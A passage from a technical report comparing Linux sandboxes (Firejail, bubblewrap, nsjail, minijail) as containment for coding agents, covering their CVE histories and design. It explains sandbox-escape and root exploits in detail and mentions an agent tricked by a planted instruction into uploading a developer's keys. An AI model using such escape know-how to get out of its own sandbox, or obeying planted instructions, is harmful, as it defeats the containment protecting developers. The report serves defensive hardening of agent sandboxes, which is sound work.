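Twelve of the 18 records appeared between January and April 2017. Those months look worse than they were, because five of the twelve records describe flaws that Firejail had fixed 14 months earlier, in version 0.9.38 (February 2016). One of the five was a simple flaw in the `--tmpfs` option, which mounts an empty in-memory file system at a path the user names. The option accepted any path, including `/etc`, and the fix restricted it to root.

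The January 2017 flaws were new, and the first took two attempts to fix. Firejail's `--private` option gives a program a fresh home directory, but Firejail still has to handle a few files from the real one, such as `.Xauthority`, which holds the key to the user's graphical display. The user owns that file and can replace it with a symbolic link. Because Firejail handled the file with root privileges, a link could redirect the operation to a file the user had no permission to access.

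Sebastian Krahmer found the flaw, and Debian's *CVE-2017-5180* links to a public mailing-list message about it from 4 January 2017. Anyone could download a working exploit by the next day, when Frackiewicz (2017), in *[firejail]local root exploit (CVE-2017-5180)*, reported the flaw to Arch Linux. Firejail's first fix, released on 7 January, covered `.Xauthority` but missed similar cases among the other hidden files in the home directory, as Debian's *CVE-2017-5940* explains. Krahmer reported these, and on 15 January Firejail released a second fix along with a major cleanup of its file-copying code.

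Martin Carpenter, who criticized Firejail's handling of privileges that same month, found CVE-2017-5207. The `--bandwidth` command changes the network speed of a running sandbox, and Firejail let the user choose the shell that made the change, which ran as root. Carpenter also found CVE-2016-10122, which has a similar cause. According to Arch Linux's security tracker, `--x11` started a display server as root, while `--env` let the user set its environment variables. Such options are reasonable in a program that runs with the user's own rights but dangerous when the program behind them runs as root, and Firejail has many options.

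Firejail's developers responded by moving code out of the main program. Version 0.9.46, released in May 2017, put most of the networking code, the seccomp configuration and the file copying for `--private` into separate executables. It also gave administrators a setting to turn off `--join`, which proved useful in 2022.

The 2021 race condition was in Firejail's overlay feature, which let a program appear to change files while the changes went to a separate directory. Firejail checked a directory and then mounted the overlay, and an attacker could interfere in the short interval between the two steps. LinuxSecurity's *Debian DSA-4849-1* (2021) credits Roman Fiedler with the discovery. Gentoo's May 2021 advisory describes a sandbox escape that could give access to the whole file system and possibly root, so a confined program could exploit the flaw as well as a local user. Firejail disabled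 overlays in February 2021 "pending multiple fixes" and removed the feature in January 2026.

### Flaws that any sandbox could have

CVE-2016-9016 is the keystroke attack on the terminal that bubblewrap's `--new-session` option prevents.

CVE-2019-12589 arose because Firejail kept a copy of the seccomp filter in a directory inside the sandbox, where the confined program could change it. The change didn't affect programs already running, but if the user later started another program in the same sandbox, Firejail loaded the altered copy and the new program ran without the intended restrictions. An agent that reuses one sandbox for many commands would be especially exposed to this kind of flaw, since a malicious package installed by one command could remove the filter from the next.

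Tim Starling found the two 2020 flaws in Firejail's `--output` option, which saves a program's output to a file. Firejail joined all the command-line arguments into one string and passed it to a shell (Bonaccorso, 2020, *Debian Security Advisory DSA-4742-1*). It also ignored `--`, which by convention marks everything after it as meant for the program, not Firejail. An attacker who controlled the program's arguments could therefore write to a file or run other commands.

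A coding agent meets that condition easily, even if it sounds demanding for a browser. The agent may save a test's output for the model to read, and the arguments may include file names from a stranger's repository. Since version 0.9.66, administrators who don't need `--output` can leave it out when compiling Firejail.

### How `--join` came to trust a fake sandbox

The 2022 flaw shows most clearly how setuid makes an ordinary programming mistake more dangerous. Matthias Gerstner (2022), a security engineer at the Linux company SUSE, described it in *firejail: local root exploit reachable via --join logic*.

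`firejail --join` starts another program inside a running sandbox, such as a shell for finding out why a confined browser has stopped responding. The user gives the ID of a process in the sandbox. Firejail must then decide whether that process belongs to a Firejail sandbox and what restrictions the new program should have. It does much of this work as root.

Firejail checked whether it had started a process by looking for a marker file in the process's own file tree. The marker had to be a regular file, owned by root, containing only the character "1". This check was reliable only if no one but Firejail could arrange such a tree, but on most distributions any user can create a user namespace and a mount namespace, then decide what appears at each path inside. A user could therefore make a process that Firejail had never started pass the check.

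When Firejail started a program in an existing sandbox, it copied the settings of the process it was joining. A normal Firejail sandbox has no_new_privs set, which stops setuid programs from granting extra privilege. The fake sandbox didn't have it set, so the new program ran without it too.

The order of the remaining steps made things worse. Firejail entered the process's mount namespace before looking up which user namespace to enter, so it did this lookup in a file tree that the attacker had arranged. It also didn't check that the namespace it entered was a user namespace, so the attacker could make this step succeed without any effect.

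The new program had the user's ordinary rights, but it was still in the machine's original user namespace, where setuid programs have their full power, and it had a file tree whose contents the attacker controlled. Linux normally prevents this combination. Programs such as `su` and `sudo` read configuration files to decide who may become root, and here they would read the attacker's versions.

An unprivileged version of `--join` couldn't have produced this result. An ordinary process can enter a private file tree only with sufficient privilege over it, which in practice means joining the user namespace that owns the tree. Inside that namespace, `su` can grant only the namespace's limited form of root. Firejail had real root, so it could enter the tree without joining the user namespace.

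The attack also needed the kernel to allow unprivileged user namespaces, without which the attacker could not have built the fake sandbox in the way Gerstner describes. The flaw combined the risks of setuid programs and user namespaces, which people often discuss as alternatives but which are both present on a typical desktop with Firejail installed.

### The repair and the five weeks before it

The repair made Firejail check that root owns the process it is joining and that no ordinary user controls it. A user who puts a convincing marker in a file tree still can't make an ordinary process belong to root.

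Three other changes support that check. Firejail opens the process's entry in `/proc`, the directory where Linux describes running processes, and performs later steps relative to that entry, which mainly prevents an attacker from swapping something between steps. It specifies the expected namespace type to the kernel, which refuses any other. As an extra precaution, it checks that the user namespace it is about to enter owns the mount namespace.

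Administrators who couldn't update immediately could put either of two lines in `/etc/firejail/firejail.config`:

```
join no
```

```
force-nonewprivs yes
```

The first turns off the faulty feature, while the second leaves it on but stops `su` and similar programs from granting root, which was the attack's last step. A similarly named compile-time option, `--enable-force-nonewprivs`, did not stop this exploit, so an administrator who relied on it was still vulnerable.

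Fixing the flaw took a little over five weeks:

- On 3 May 2022, Gerstner wrote to Firejail's security contact.
- By 13 May, the email had still not reached the developers because of technical problems. Gerstner got their attention through a GitHub issue and then passed on the details.
- On 19 May, he obtained the CVE number.
- On 30 May, he and the developers began to review a first version of the fix.
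- On 8 June, after several revisions, the developers published the patch and Gerstner published his report.

Firejail 0.9.70, which contains the fix, came out the next day. According to the release notes in Firejail's source code, Birk Blechschmidt independently reported the same flaw at about the same time, also with a working exploit. Since two people found it within weeks of each other, an attacker could have found it too. Murray (2022), of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, pointed out on 9 June that the developers had already added two corrections to the published patch.

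### How distributions responded

Gerstner's exploit worked on current versions of openSUSE, Debian, Arch Linux, Gentoo and Fedora. On Fedora, another layer of access control, probably SELinux, interfered with the exploit but didn't stop it. Of the five distributions, only openSUSE's packaging reduced the number of people who could use the exploit, because it lets only members of the `firejail` group run Firejail.

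Debian issued a security update fixing the flaw in its stable release on 22 June, two weeks after the announcement. Red Hat rated the flaw as high severity but closed its report within hours because none of its commercially supported products contains Firejail, according to *CVE-2022-31214 firejail* (Skrabec, 2022).

That left the fix to Fedora's volunteers, but the package's maintainer was inactive. In Red Hat's *CVE-2022-31214 firejail* (2022), another volunteer, Maxwell G, wrote on 7 September that he had updated the package himself and asked for the fix to go into the Fedora 37 beta. The Mageia distribution published its update on 1 October (*Updated firejail packages fix security vulnerability*, 2022). Gentoo (2023) repeated the two configuration settings in its advisory and dropped `firejail-lts`, the long-term support version.

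Distributions often add a security fix to an old version instead of moving to a new one. Debian's *CVE-2022-31214* marks package 0.9.64.4-2+deb11u1 as fixed, although Firejail itself first included the fix in 0.9.70. An agent's installer should therefore check the distribution's package version, because comparing only Firejail's version number could lead it to reject a safe copy.

Before 2022, Debian's package had also turned off Firejail's cgroup option by default, because users could move their processes into groups with looser limits. It had restricted networking too, because a new network namespace could bypass the machine's firewall rules. Both features worked as intended, but because Firejail is setuid, they let users do things that the administrator had reserved for root.

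### What has changed since 2022

In version 0.9.72, released in January 2023, the developers removed or disabled several features that had caused trouble. They removed the `--shell` option behind the 2017 root shell and the cgroup option that Debian had turned off, and they disabled `--chroot` by default. They also strengthened `force-nonewprivs` and added a warning about setuid programs to the documentation.

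Firejail's developers also base their defense on that warning, presenting the design in the manual as a trade-off between security and ease of use. The trade-off is reasonable for a home user who wants to confine a browser without learning about namespaces. A coding agent's developers write the sandbox options once for all their users, so they gain less from the ease of use and still install the setuid program on every user's machine.

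No later flaw has received a CVE number, but the release notes do list security changes. Version 0.9.80, from March 2026, requires a path in `--profile=FILE` because a bare file name has "security implications". An agent that supplies its own profile should therefore pass the full path. The same version updated Firejail's list of terminal programs that a confined program could use to escape.

Firejail depends on a few people, which affects how quickly it can respond to the next serious report. In July 2025, two maintainers published version 0.9.76 themselves because they had been unable to reach netblue30, the usual release manager, for over a month (Firejail, 2025). A change in Xorg, a widely used Linux display system, had broken many graphical programs under the previous version of Firejail, and the two maintainers didn't want to delay the repair any longer. Since 0.9.78, the documentation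 has listed only the latest release and the development version as supported. Debian's stable release has 0.9.74, so its users depend on Debian to adapt any fix.

### What the number of CVEs leaves out

A flaw gets a CVE number only if someone requests one. In September 2016, Firejail 0.9.42 fixed a sandbox escape through the terminal, a gap in the seccomp filter and several races between check and use, but the release notes give no CVE numbers for them. They also give none for a flaw tracked in *firejail new security issue fixed upstream in 0.9.68* (Walser, 2022), in which the `--private-cwd` option, which sets the working directory, leaked access to the entire file system. Ada's Firejail command uses that option, but versions with the leak would reject the command because it also uses `--deterministic-shutdown`, which first appeared in 0.9.68.

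The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people have looked for them. Popular setuid programs attract security researchers because a flaw in one can give an attacker root on many machines. In 2026, for example, researchers found two ways to gain root through snap-confine, the privileged program that builds sandboxes for Ubuntu's snap packages (Qualys, *snap-confine + systemd-tmpfiles = root (CVE-2026-3888)*, 2026; Mascellino, *Ubuntu snap-confine Vulnerability Enables Local Root Access*, 2026). A tool with fewer known flaws than Firejail may have better code or may just have had fewer reviewers.

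A few determined people can greatly change the number of known flaws. Carpenter found at least three of Firejail's 18, and Krahmer found two in less than two weeks. The four years without a new CVE are therefore hard to interpret. Firejail has removed risky features and tightened `--join`, so it is probably safer than it was in 2022. But it also went more than two years without a recorded flaw after April 2017, and three more root or filter flaws followed.

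## What flaws have been found in bubblewrap, nsjail and minijail?

Debian's list from September 2026 has six CVEs for bubblewrap, a third as many as for Firejail. At least three of the six mattered only where bubblewrap was setuid root, and current versions refuse to run that way. Nobody appears to have published a CVE for nsjail or minijail, perhaps because fewer people have looked for flaws in them.

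| CVE | Affected versions | Needed setuid? | Harm | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016-8659 | Before 0.1.3 | Yes | A local user could gain privileges | 0.1.3 |
| 2017-5226 | Before 0.1.6 | No | A confined program could type into the user's terminal | 0.1.6 |
| 2019-12439 | Before 0.3.3 | Not mentioned in the records | Another local user could block bubblewrap or possibly run code | 0.3.3 |
| 2020-5291 | 0.4.0 | Yes, with user namespaces also on | A local user could gain root | 0.4.1 |
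| 2026-41163 | 0.11.0 and 0.11.1 | Yes | A local user could make forbidden mounts and gain root | 0.11.2 |
| 2026-87766 | Before 0.12.0 | No | Bubblewrap could create files outside the sandbox | 0.12.0 |

The last flaw matters most for coding agents because it affects ordinary installations and an agent can meet its conditions just by running several commands in the same project.

### How users took control of setuid bubblewrap

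All three setuid flaws let a user control a process that had root's power or could call on it.

In setuid mode, bubblewrap split the sandbox setup between two processes. One kept its privileges and performed a short list of operations, such as mounting a directory. The other dropped its privileges and requested these operations from the first through a socket. A bug in the second process was therefore less likely to give an attacker root.

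This protection fails if the user can control the unprivileged process. Linux lets users control their own processes with `ptrace`, but it normally blocks this for a process that has just given up root's privileges. Bubblewrap removed that block by marking the process "dumpable", because it otherwise couldn't use some of its own files in `/proc`. A user could then take over the process and send their own requests.

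Krahmer (2016), in *bubblewrap LPE*, reported this weakness three months before he found two of Firejail's root flaws. Forged mount requests achieved little because they affected only bubblewrap's own mount namespace, but a forged hostname request could rename the whole machine. Krahmer thought an attacker could combine this with a bug in the bash shell to run code as another user. The maintainers released version 0.1.3 within five days. Larsson (2016), in *Bubblewrap security errata*, reported that the flaw affected the Debian and Arch Linux builds but not those that relied on user namespaces, such as Ubuntu's and Fedora's.

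The weakness returned as CVE-2026-41163. In October 2024, version 0.11.0 added overlay mounts, and bubblewrap (2024) excluded setuid installations from the feature. But the privileged process didn't enforce this restriction, and the unprivileged process was dumpable again. The reason given in a code comment was that the process had no privileges left by then. It had none of its own, but it could still send requests to a process running as root.

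François Diakhaté reported the flaw. Version 0.11.2 contained two changes to address it, which Debian (2026) had also added to its older package. Alexander Larsson, one of bubblewrap's authors, stopped the unprivileged process from becoming dumpable while it could still send requests. Diakhaté made the privileged process refuse overlay mounts in setuid mode, which would block them even if an attacker found another way to forge a request. The code already had a similar check for the hostname, with a comment about forged requests, but not for overlays.

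Few machines were at risk, since most distributions had stopped using setuid mode years earlier. Ubuntu 25.10 and 26.04 still contained the faulty code, and *USN-8288-1* (2026) announced fixed packages on 20 May. Ubuntu 24.04 and older releases were not affected, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41163*. Gentoo's Bubblewrap advisory, which warns of root access in setuid mode, didn't appear until 14 August.

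CVE-2020-5291 affected only bubblewrap 0.4.0. Its new `--userns2` option could leave the setuid process running as root while the user could trace it. The attack also needed unprivileged user namespaces, which were usually off on machines that used setuid bubblewrap. Debian's *CVE-2020-5291* lists a few exposed combinations, including Arch's hardened kernel, but in each case an administrator first had to turn user namespaces on. As with Firejail's `--join` flaw, the danger came from combining a setuid program with unprivileged user namespaces.

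### Two older flaws in ordinary installations

CVE-2017-5226 exposed bubblewrap to the same keystroke attack that affected Firejail. The maintainers fixed it in 2017, and Flatpak needed an update at the same time, according to Bícha in *bubblewrap escape via TIOCSTI ioctl*. *Release 0.1.6 (CVE-2017-5226)* says that many other programs have the same problem and suggests that the best fix is probably in the kernel. Callers still have to prevent the attack themselves, usually with `--new-session`.

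In CVE-2019-12439, bubblewrap used a temporary directory in `/tmp` as a mount point. Every user can write to `/tmp`, so another user on the same machine could interfere with the directory. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-12439* (2019) rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10. Bubblewrap's maintainers called it "mostly theoretical" in release notes that Vivier (2019) quotes in a Gentoo bug report, *&lt;sys-apps/bubblewrap-0.4.1*.

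The maintainers' view seems more accurate for a laptop. The attack worked only if `XDG_RUNTIME_DIR`, a variable that normally names a private directory for each logged-in user, was unset. It also required that an administrator had turned off a kernel protection against malicious symbolic links, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2019-12439 bubblewrap* (2019). The first condition is more likely on a server. In the same report, Bill Nottingham noted that Tower, Red Hat's automation server, ran bubblewrap from a system account without a login session. An agent on a build server may well run the same way.

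### How bubblewrap could create files outside the sandbox

Before bubblewrap starts a command, it creates any missing files or directories that it needs as mount points in the new file tree. At this stage, it can still access the machine's real file tree.

Before version 0.12.0, if a directory on the path to a mount point was a symbolic link leading out of the sandbox's file tree, bubblewrap followed it and created the missing file or directory on the host. McVittie (2026), in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox*, stresses that this happens before anything runs in the sandbox. A command therefore can't use the flaw to escape its current sandbox, but it can leave a link that bubblewrap follows when setting up the next one.

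The advisory's main example is Flatpak, where a malicious application can supply the directory in which bubblewrap creates files. The same can happen with a coding agent. Suppose Ada's agent installs a package and then runs her tests, each in a new sandbox with write access to the same project. The package's installation script can leave a symbolic link in the project that points to another part of her home directory. The link is broken inside the first sandbox, which doesn't contain the rest of her home directory. But when the agent starts the tests, bubblewrap sets up the second sandbox with Ada's normal permissions and can follow the link to the real directory.

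Ada's basic bubblewrap command avoids the problem because it doesn't create anything inside the project. The risk appears when an agent adds mounts there, even protective ones, such as those that stop commands from writing Git hooks or editor settings that don't exist yet. Even a fresh checkout may be unsafe, because a Git repository can contain symbolic links.

The damage depends on what the agent has bubblewrap create. The attacker can choose the location but usually not the arguments, so the result may be only an empty directory in the wrong place. The damage would be worse if the agent used `--file` to write a configuration file into the project, especially if the file's content also came from the project. Bubblewrap creates the file with the caller's rights, so an attacker gets root's rights only if root runs the agent.

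### The repair and what it leaves to the agent

Version 0.12.0 looks up these paths with `openat2`, a system call that can treat a chosen directory as the root of the file tree. Bubblewrap chooses the root of the sandbox's new tree, so a link to `/etc` leads to the sandbox's `/etc` and not the host's. The kernel enforces this during the lookup, so there is no gap between checking a path and using it that another process could exploit.

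On kernels without `openat2`, bubblewrap falls back to its own code for following links. Debian left this fallback out of its package so that bubblewrap always uses the safer kernel feature, which means the package needs a kernel at least as new as Debian 11's. The package can therefore fail when an agent runs in a Debian container on an older host, because the container uses the host's kernel.

The repair covers only paths that bubblewrap looks up inside the new tree. The agent still decides which real directories to mount, and its own code can follow a bad link. OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) describes such a flaw in Codex. If a user ran Codex in a malicious repository, links could make it overwrite files outside the permitted directory and possibly run an attacker's code. In April 2026, Codex's developers added tests for links in writable directories and protected paths, according to OpenAI's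 *codex-linux-sandbox*.

Bubblewrap 0.10.0 added the `--bind-fd` option, which lets an agent open a directory, check it, and pass the open directory to bubblewrap. This prevents another process from replacing the directory with a link between the check and the mount. According to the release notes, Flatpak needed the option to fix CVE-2024-42472, a flaw in Flatpak itself.

Bubblewrap 0.12.0 also introduced `--not-a-security-boundary`, an option that a coding agent should avoid. It lets bubblewrap continue even if some setup steps fail, according to the release notes. This suits programs that want a different file tree for convenience, but a coding agent needs the command to stop if, for example, bubblewrap can't make a directory read-only.

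### Which distributions were still vulnerable?

| Distribution | Status of CVE-2026-87766 |
|---|---|
| Debian 11 and 12 | Vulnerable, with no fix planned |
| Debian 13 | Fixed by the security update to 0.12.0 |
| Debian testing and unstable | Fixed in 0.12.0 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, 9 and 10 | Updates available since 19 October 2026 |
| Fedora | Probably fixed in supported versions by the update to 0.12.0 |

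Debian decided not to fix bubblewrap in Debian 11 and 12 because the relevant code had been completely rewritten in the new release, which made the fix hard to backport, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-87766*. In Debian 13, it replaced bubblewrap 0.11.0 with 0.12.0. Debian 13 machines that don't receive security updates still have the vulnerable version.

Red Hat rated the flaw high severity and released its first fixes more than seven weeks after the public announcement. It published another update for version 9 on 11 November, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-87766 bubblewrap* (2026). The Fedora entry in the table is based on a comment by McVittie in the same report, where he added that he isn't a Fedora developer.

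Someone who has to stay on Debian 12 can build bubblewrap 0.12.0 separately and point the agent to it. Otherwise, the agent should not let bubblewrap create anything inside a directory that earlier commands could change. An agent that bundles its own copy of bubblewrap needs a separate update, because the distribution's package manager won't replace that copy. Old setuid installations are still vulnerable because the maintainers haven't backported the fix to any version that supports setuid.

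### Why nsjail and minijail have no comparable record

Some security-related changes to these tools have no CVE records. Nsjail 3.6 made read-only mounts more reliable. In minijail, a 2026 change added validation for the arguments of `-k`, which mounts a file system. Another extended its Landlock rules to `ioctl`, the system call programs use to control devices, according to Google's change list. The titles of these changes don't show whether anyone could have exploited the earlier behavior.

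A serious flaw can be public before it has a CVE number. The bubblewrap maintainers announced the symbolic-link flaw on 27 August 2026 under a GitHub advisory number because they had not yet received the CVE number they had requested.

Minijail may also have few reported flaws because of its purpose. If a researcher showed that a malicious program could escape, Google could reasonably answer that minijail was never meant to contain it. The escape would still matter for a coding agent that installs unknown packages.

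Bubblewrap and Firejail have probably had more outside scrutiny than nsjail and minijail. Flatpak, Steam and GNOME's image library all use bubblewrap, so it is on many Linux desktops, and distributions' security teams have good reason to examine it. Unlike Firejail, nsjail and minijail don't normally run setuid, so a bug in them is less useful to a local attacker.

Organizers of hacking contests give skilled strangers shells inside nsjail, and the Chromium project describes minijail as part of the barrier between the Chrome browser and ChromeOS's more powerful system services. This use counts in both tools' favor, but there is little public record of what people tried and whether it worked.

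Nsjail also gives researchers less guidance on reporting flaws. In April 2025, ecosyste.ms listed no security policy file for its repository.

A scanner that compares installed software with CVE records may not flag an old copy of nsjail or minijail that lacks an important fix. Agent developers who use either tool may therefore miss fixes unless they follow its releases and code changes directly.

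## How much code must be trusted, who has reviewed it, and what is it meant to withstand?

Firejail's source package contains nearly eleven times as much C code as bubblewrap's, according to the line counts Debian publishes for its packages. Debian uses SLOCCount, which counts physical source lines, excluding comments and blank lines.

| Package | Released | Lines of C in Debian's count |
|---|---|---|
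| Bubblewrap 0.8.0 | Early 2023 | 4,156 |
| Bubblewrap 0.11.0 | October 2024 | 4,541 |
| Bubblewrap 0.11.1 | March 2026 | 4,545 |
| Firejail 0.9.64.4 | February 2021 | 32,516 |
| Firejail 0.9.80 | March 2026 | 48,772 |

By Debian's counts, Firejail's code grew by half in about five years, and Bubblewrap's grew by 9% in the three years after version 0.8.0. Bubblewrap's developers have since removed the setuid code and rewritten how it looks up paths, so its current total will be a little different.

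These totals cover all the C in each package, including code that isn't used to build a sandbox. Firejail's total includes helper programs and monitoring tools, not all of which run as root. It leaves out the profiles and 9,427 lines of test scripts, which Debian counts separately. Nobody seems to have published a count of only the lines that run with root privileges, so 48,772 is an upper limit for Firejail. For bubblewrap, Debian's *Index of /data/main/b/bubblewrap/0.11.0-2* lists four C files and their headers, with the tests in a separate directory. In current versions, this code has root privileges only if root starts it.

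There appears to be no count by the same method for nsjail or minijail. Installed size is a weak substitute, because it depends on the compiler and can include documentation. It is listed as 0.44 MB for Google's minijail in T2, a kit for building Linux systems, and 0.2 MB for bubblewrap in PureOS, a Debian-based distribution. Minijail is therefore probably small too, but these figures are too rough for a closer comparison.

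A user also has to trust the libraries a tool loads. For nsjail, these include Protocol Buffers, Kafel and libnl, which it uses to set up network interfaces. Minijail and bubblewrap both use libcap, a library for managing capabilities.

Minijail's developers avoided a large library so that they could make their system call filters stricter. According to the historical notes in Google's README, minijail's predecessor depended on a base library from the Chromium browser, which made system calls of its own, for example when a process exited. The developers didn't want their filters to have to allow those calls, so they removed the library.

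### Why size matters most when the code runs as root

Any line of code may contain a mistake, and the harm it does depends on the program's privileges and on who controls its input. Firejail does badly on both points because it starts as root and any program in the developer's account can choose its options. So even options that the coding agent never uses add to the risk.

Even a feature that only removes permissions can be dangerous in a program with root privileges. In a public discussion of Firejail's root flaw in January 2017, Carpenter worried that any user could apply any seccomp filter to any program. Another participant, sivmu, replied that users could already do this because seccomp needs no privileges and only restricts what a program may do.

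The reply omits that an ordinary process must set no_new_privs before it installs a filter. This requirement protects setuid programs. If such a program starts as root and asks the kernel to switch to an ordinary user, a filter could skip the call and report success, and the program would continue running as root. Firejail has the privilege to install a filter without setting no_new_privs, so its own code has to prevent this attack.

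Bubblewrap and nsjail normally run with only the developer's rights, so only the confined command gains anything by attacking them. The command can influence little of their code, because most of that code runs before the command starts. However, an earlier command can affect setup by changing files that setup uses, as in the symbolic-link flaw of August 2026.

Bubblewrap 0.11.0 is small, at about 4,500 lines of C, but it contained a serious setuid flaw, which McVittie announced in April 2026. In that version's README, the maintainers wrote that they believed the tool did not allow privilege escalation.

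### What "audited" means here

In the same README's comparison with Firejail, bubblewrap's developers say they believe it is "much easier to audit a small setuid program" and to leave features such as filtering access to the sound server to an unprivileged process. Being easier to audit doesn't mean that anyone has audited it. None of the four projects appears to have published a commissioned audit, in which a project or sponsor hires outside specialists to examine an agreed part of the code.

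The closest equivalent is a review of bubblewrap by Ubuntu's security team in September 2018. It followed a request from Bícha, in *[MIR] bubblewrap* to move the package into `main`, the part of the distribution that Canonical supports. GNOME had begun to use bubblewrap to confine the programs that make picture and video thumbnails. Ubuntu 17.10 shipped without this protection because the request was still pending.

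The reviewer, Alex Murray, examined bubblewrap's code and ran two automated bug-finding programs on it. One reported an error and the other gave four warnings, all of which Murray judged to be false alarms. Murray also found that bubblewrap checked its memory allocations, appeared to handle temporary files securely and dropped its privileges correctly.

Murray objected that Bubblewrap was setuid, although Ubuntu's kernel made this unnecessary, and that its tests didn't run when Ubuntu built the package. Ubuntu removed the setuid setting and accepted version 0.3.1.

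That version contained at least two flaws that were found later, the unsafe use of `/tmp` and the symbolic-link flaw. The review led to an improvement, the removal of setuid, but a competent reviewer with two analysis tools missed both flaws in a program of a few thousand lines.

Another Ubuntu developer, Didier Roche-Tolomelli, objected to an unexplained binary file among bubblewrap's demonstrations. McVittie believed it was a compiled seccomp filter from an older version of Flatpak. A coding agent that comes with a compiled filter creates the same problem for reviewers, so its developers should publish the filter's source too.

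Other people have looked for flaws in parts of the tools. Krahmer responsibly reported many security problems, according to the notes for bubblewrap 0.1.3, which Debian preserves. Gerstner studied Firejail's `--join` feature in detail, then went through several versions of the fix with Firejail's developers. This examination was probably deeper than Ubuntu's review of bubblewrap, but it covered only one feature.

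No similar outside review of nsjail or minijail seems to be public. Minijail's developers use Gerrit, a code-review system, so a colleague normally reads each change before it is merged. There is little public evidence that anyone has systematically fuzzed any of the four tools.

### Tests and upkeep

A useful test of a sandbox has to create a real one, which many build machines don't allow. Bubblewrap's test suite skips its tests on a machine where even the simplest sandbox fails. One of the tests, which appears in a patch from AlmaLinux, mounts the current directory at `/tmp` in a sandbox and checks that a program inside the sandbox can read a file from that directory.

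In the discussion that Bícha opened, McVittie explained that this happened on all of Debian's and Ubuntu's official build machines. A successful package build therefore didn't show that the sandbox worked, and Ubuntu ran the tests separately on isolated machines. According to bubblewrap's release notes, newer versions of Ubuntu also broke its automatic tests on GitHub until a contributor enabled user namespaces there. A team that tests an agent in a container should check that its sandbox tests actually ran.

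Firejail's test scripts use Expect, a program that automates interactive command-line software. They have shrunk from 13,512 lines in version 0.9.64.4 to 9,427 now, while the C code has grown by half. The shorter test suite may be better, but the trend isn't reassuring. Minijail has unit tests, which check individual functions, and Google's change list shows a developer tidying them in September 2026.

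Debian's package tracker lists five new Bubblewrap releases in 2026, after none in 2025. Two of the five fixed security flaws. The latest, 0.13.1, reached Debian on 14 October, so someone who installs 0.12.0 today gets the symbolic-link fix but is two releases behind.

The copy of nsjail in Android's source code last took in changes from the main project in 2022, so it lacks the changes in version 3.6. This copy is on a Google website and is easy to mistake for the current program.

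### The work that bubblewrap leaves to its caller

Bubblewrap is small partly because other programs handle some tasks. In the Ubuntu discussion, McVittie gave the seccomp filter as an example. Bubblewrap started with high privileges at the time, so its developers kept the number of libraries to a minimum. Flatpak, which had no special privileges, built the filter with libseccomp and passed it to bubblewrap.

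Debian counts 14,441 lines of C in libseccomp 2.3.1, an old version, which is over three times as many as in bubblewrap. Flatpak's users still had to trust that code, but it ran without root privileges, so a bug in it could do less harm. That benefit is smaller now that bubblewrap has no more privilege than its caller.

A fair comparison with Firejail would add the agent's own sandbox code to bubblewrap's 4,500 lines. Firejail's code and profiles include decisions that bubblewrap leaves to the agent, such as which system calls to block and which files and sockets to hide. The agent may also have to process paths from a stranger's repository. If the agent mounts the developer's home directory by mistake, a test running in the sandbox can read the SSH keys even though bubblewrap has worked correctly.

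In their current security policy, bubblewrap's maintainers class CVE-2017-5226, which let a confined program type into the user's terminal, as a vulnerability in Flatpak rather than bubblewrap. By the same reasoning, if a coding agent leaves out `--new-session` and doesn't block the attack in its seccomp filter, the vulnerability is in the agent, and updating bubblewrap won't fix it.

### What the makers had in mind

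A coding agent runs code that the model just wrote and packages that nobody on the project has read. Minijail is intended for only some of this code. According to Google's README, it is only for known programs, and not even for those that might load a shared library an attacker controls.

`npm test` runs `node`, which comes from a trusted distribution but executes whatever JavaScript the project and its packages contain, so an attacker who controls a package controls what the process does. Many npm and Python packages also include compiled libraries, which the interpreter loads into its own process. A library that a program loads at startup can run code before minijail's filter takes effect, unless the caller adds `-T static`.

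Minijail's README also mentions the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its own rights. An agent that obeys a planted instruction and runs `curl` to upload the developer's keys fits this description well. `curl` is a known program, and a file tree without the keys would prevent the theft. Minijail's stated purpose therefore covers many commands an agent runs by mistake or because it was deceived, but not the installation of a malicious package.

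Code that the model has just written falls between these cases. It is usually not hostile, but it isn't a known program either.

Firejail's developers design it for desktop programs and home users. That use can still involve hostile code, because an attacker who exploits a browser bug can run code inside the browser's sandbox. But a browser behaves fairly predictably and runs under a profile that many people have tried, while an agent's developers would have to write and test their own profile.

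According to the package description in PureOS, bubblewrap is meant to contain "semi-trusted applications", such as Flatpak apps, thumbnail programs and parts of web browsers. A newly uploaded npm package from an unknown author deserves less trust than these.

In practice, bubblewrap's maintainers treat a malicious program as something a sandbox should withstand. The main example in McVittie's announcement of the symbolic-link flaw was an attack by a malicious or compromised Flatpak app, and the maintainers told all affected users to update. For an agent's developers, this response is better evidence than the wording of a package description, although it still assumes that the caller chose suitable options.

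Bubblewrap's `--not-a-security-boundary` option is for callers, such as Steam, that don't want a security barrier. According to Arch Linux's manual page, bubblewrap with this option still stops if it can't create a namespace or drop capabilities, but future versions may ignore more failures. Anyone who adapts a bubblewrap command from another program should check for this option and remove it.

Nsjail's developers evidently expect some programs to try to get out, although the README gives no threat model. The uses it lists include hacking contests and fuzzing, which are both close to running hostile code. The help text marks `--skip_setsid`, which keeps a jailed program attached to the user's terminal, as dangerous, and describes a jail with `--no_pivotroot` as escapable in some configurations.

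They don't promise that nsjail will stop them, however, and a failure does less harm on a contest server than on a developer's laptop. Contest organizers can keep everything valuable off the server and rebuild it after a break-in. The laptop contains private keys and unpublished work, and reinstalling the system doesn't help once someone has copied them.

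## Which of these tools do coding agents and code-running services use?

Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Zed use bubblewrap to confine their agents' commands on Linux. ExploitGym, an AI research benchmark, runs its agents under nsjail inside a virtual machine. Firejail's best-known users are still home users, and minijail's are still the system services of ChromeOS and Android, as their developers intended.

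Bubblewrap leaves the policy to its caller, so the three coding agents protect a developer to different degrees although they all start `bwrap`.

### What Claude Code adds to bubblewrap

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the sandbox as a way to limit an agent's access to files and the network "without the overhead of spinning up and managing a container." The code is in an open-source package, `@anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime`, which other programs can also use.

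Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user runs `/sandbox` or changes a setting. It covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The file tools, hooks and local MCP servers (helper programs that give the model extra tools) run outside it. If Ada hides a file from shell commands, the agent's Read tool can still open it unless she adds a separate permission rule.

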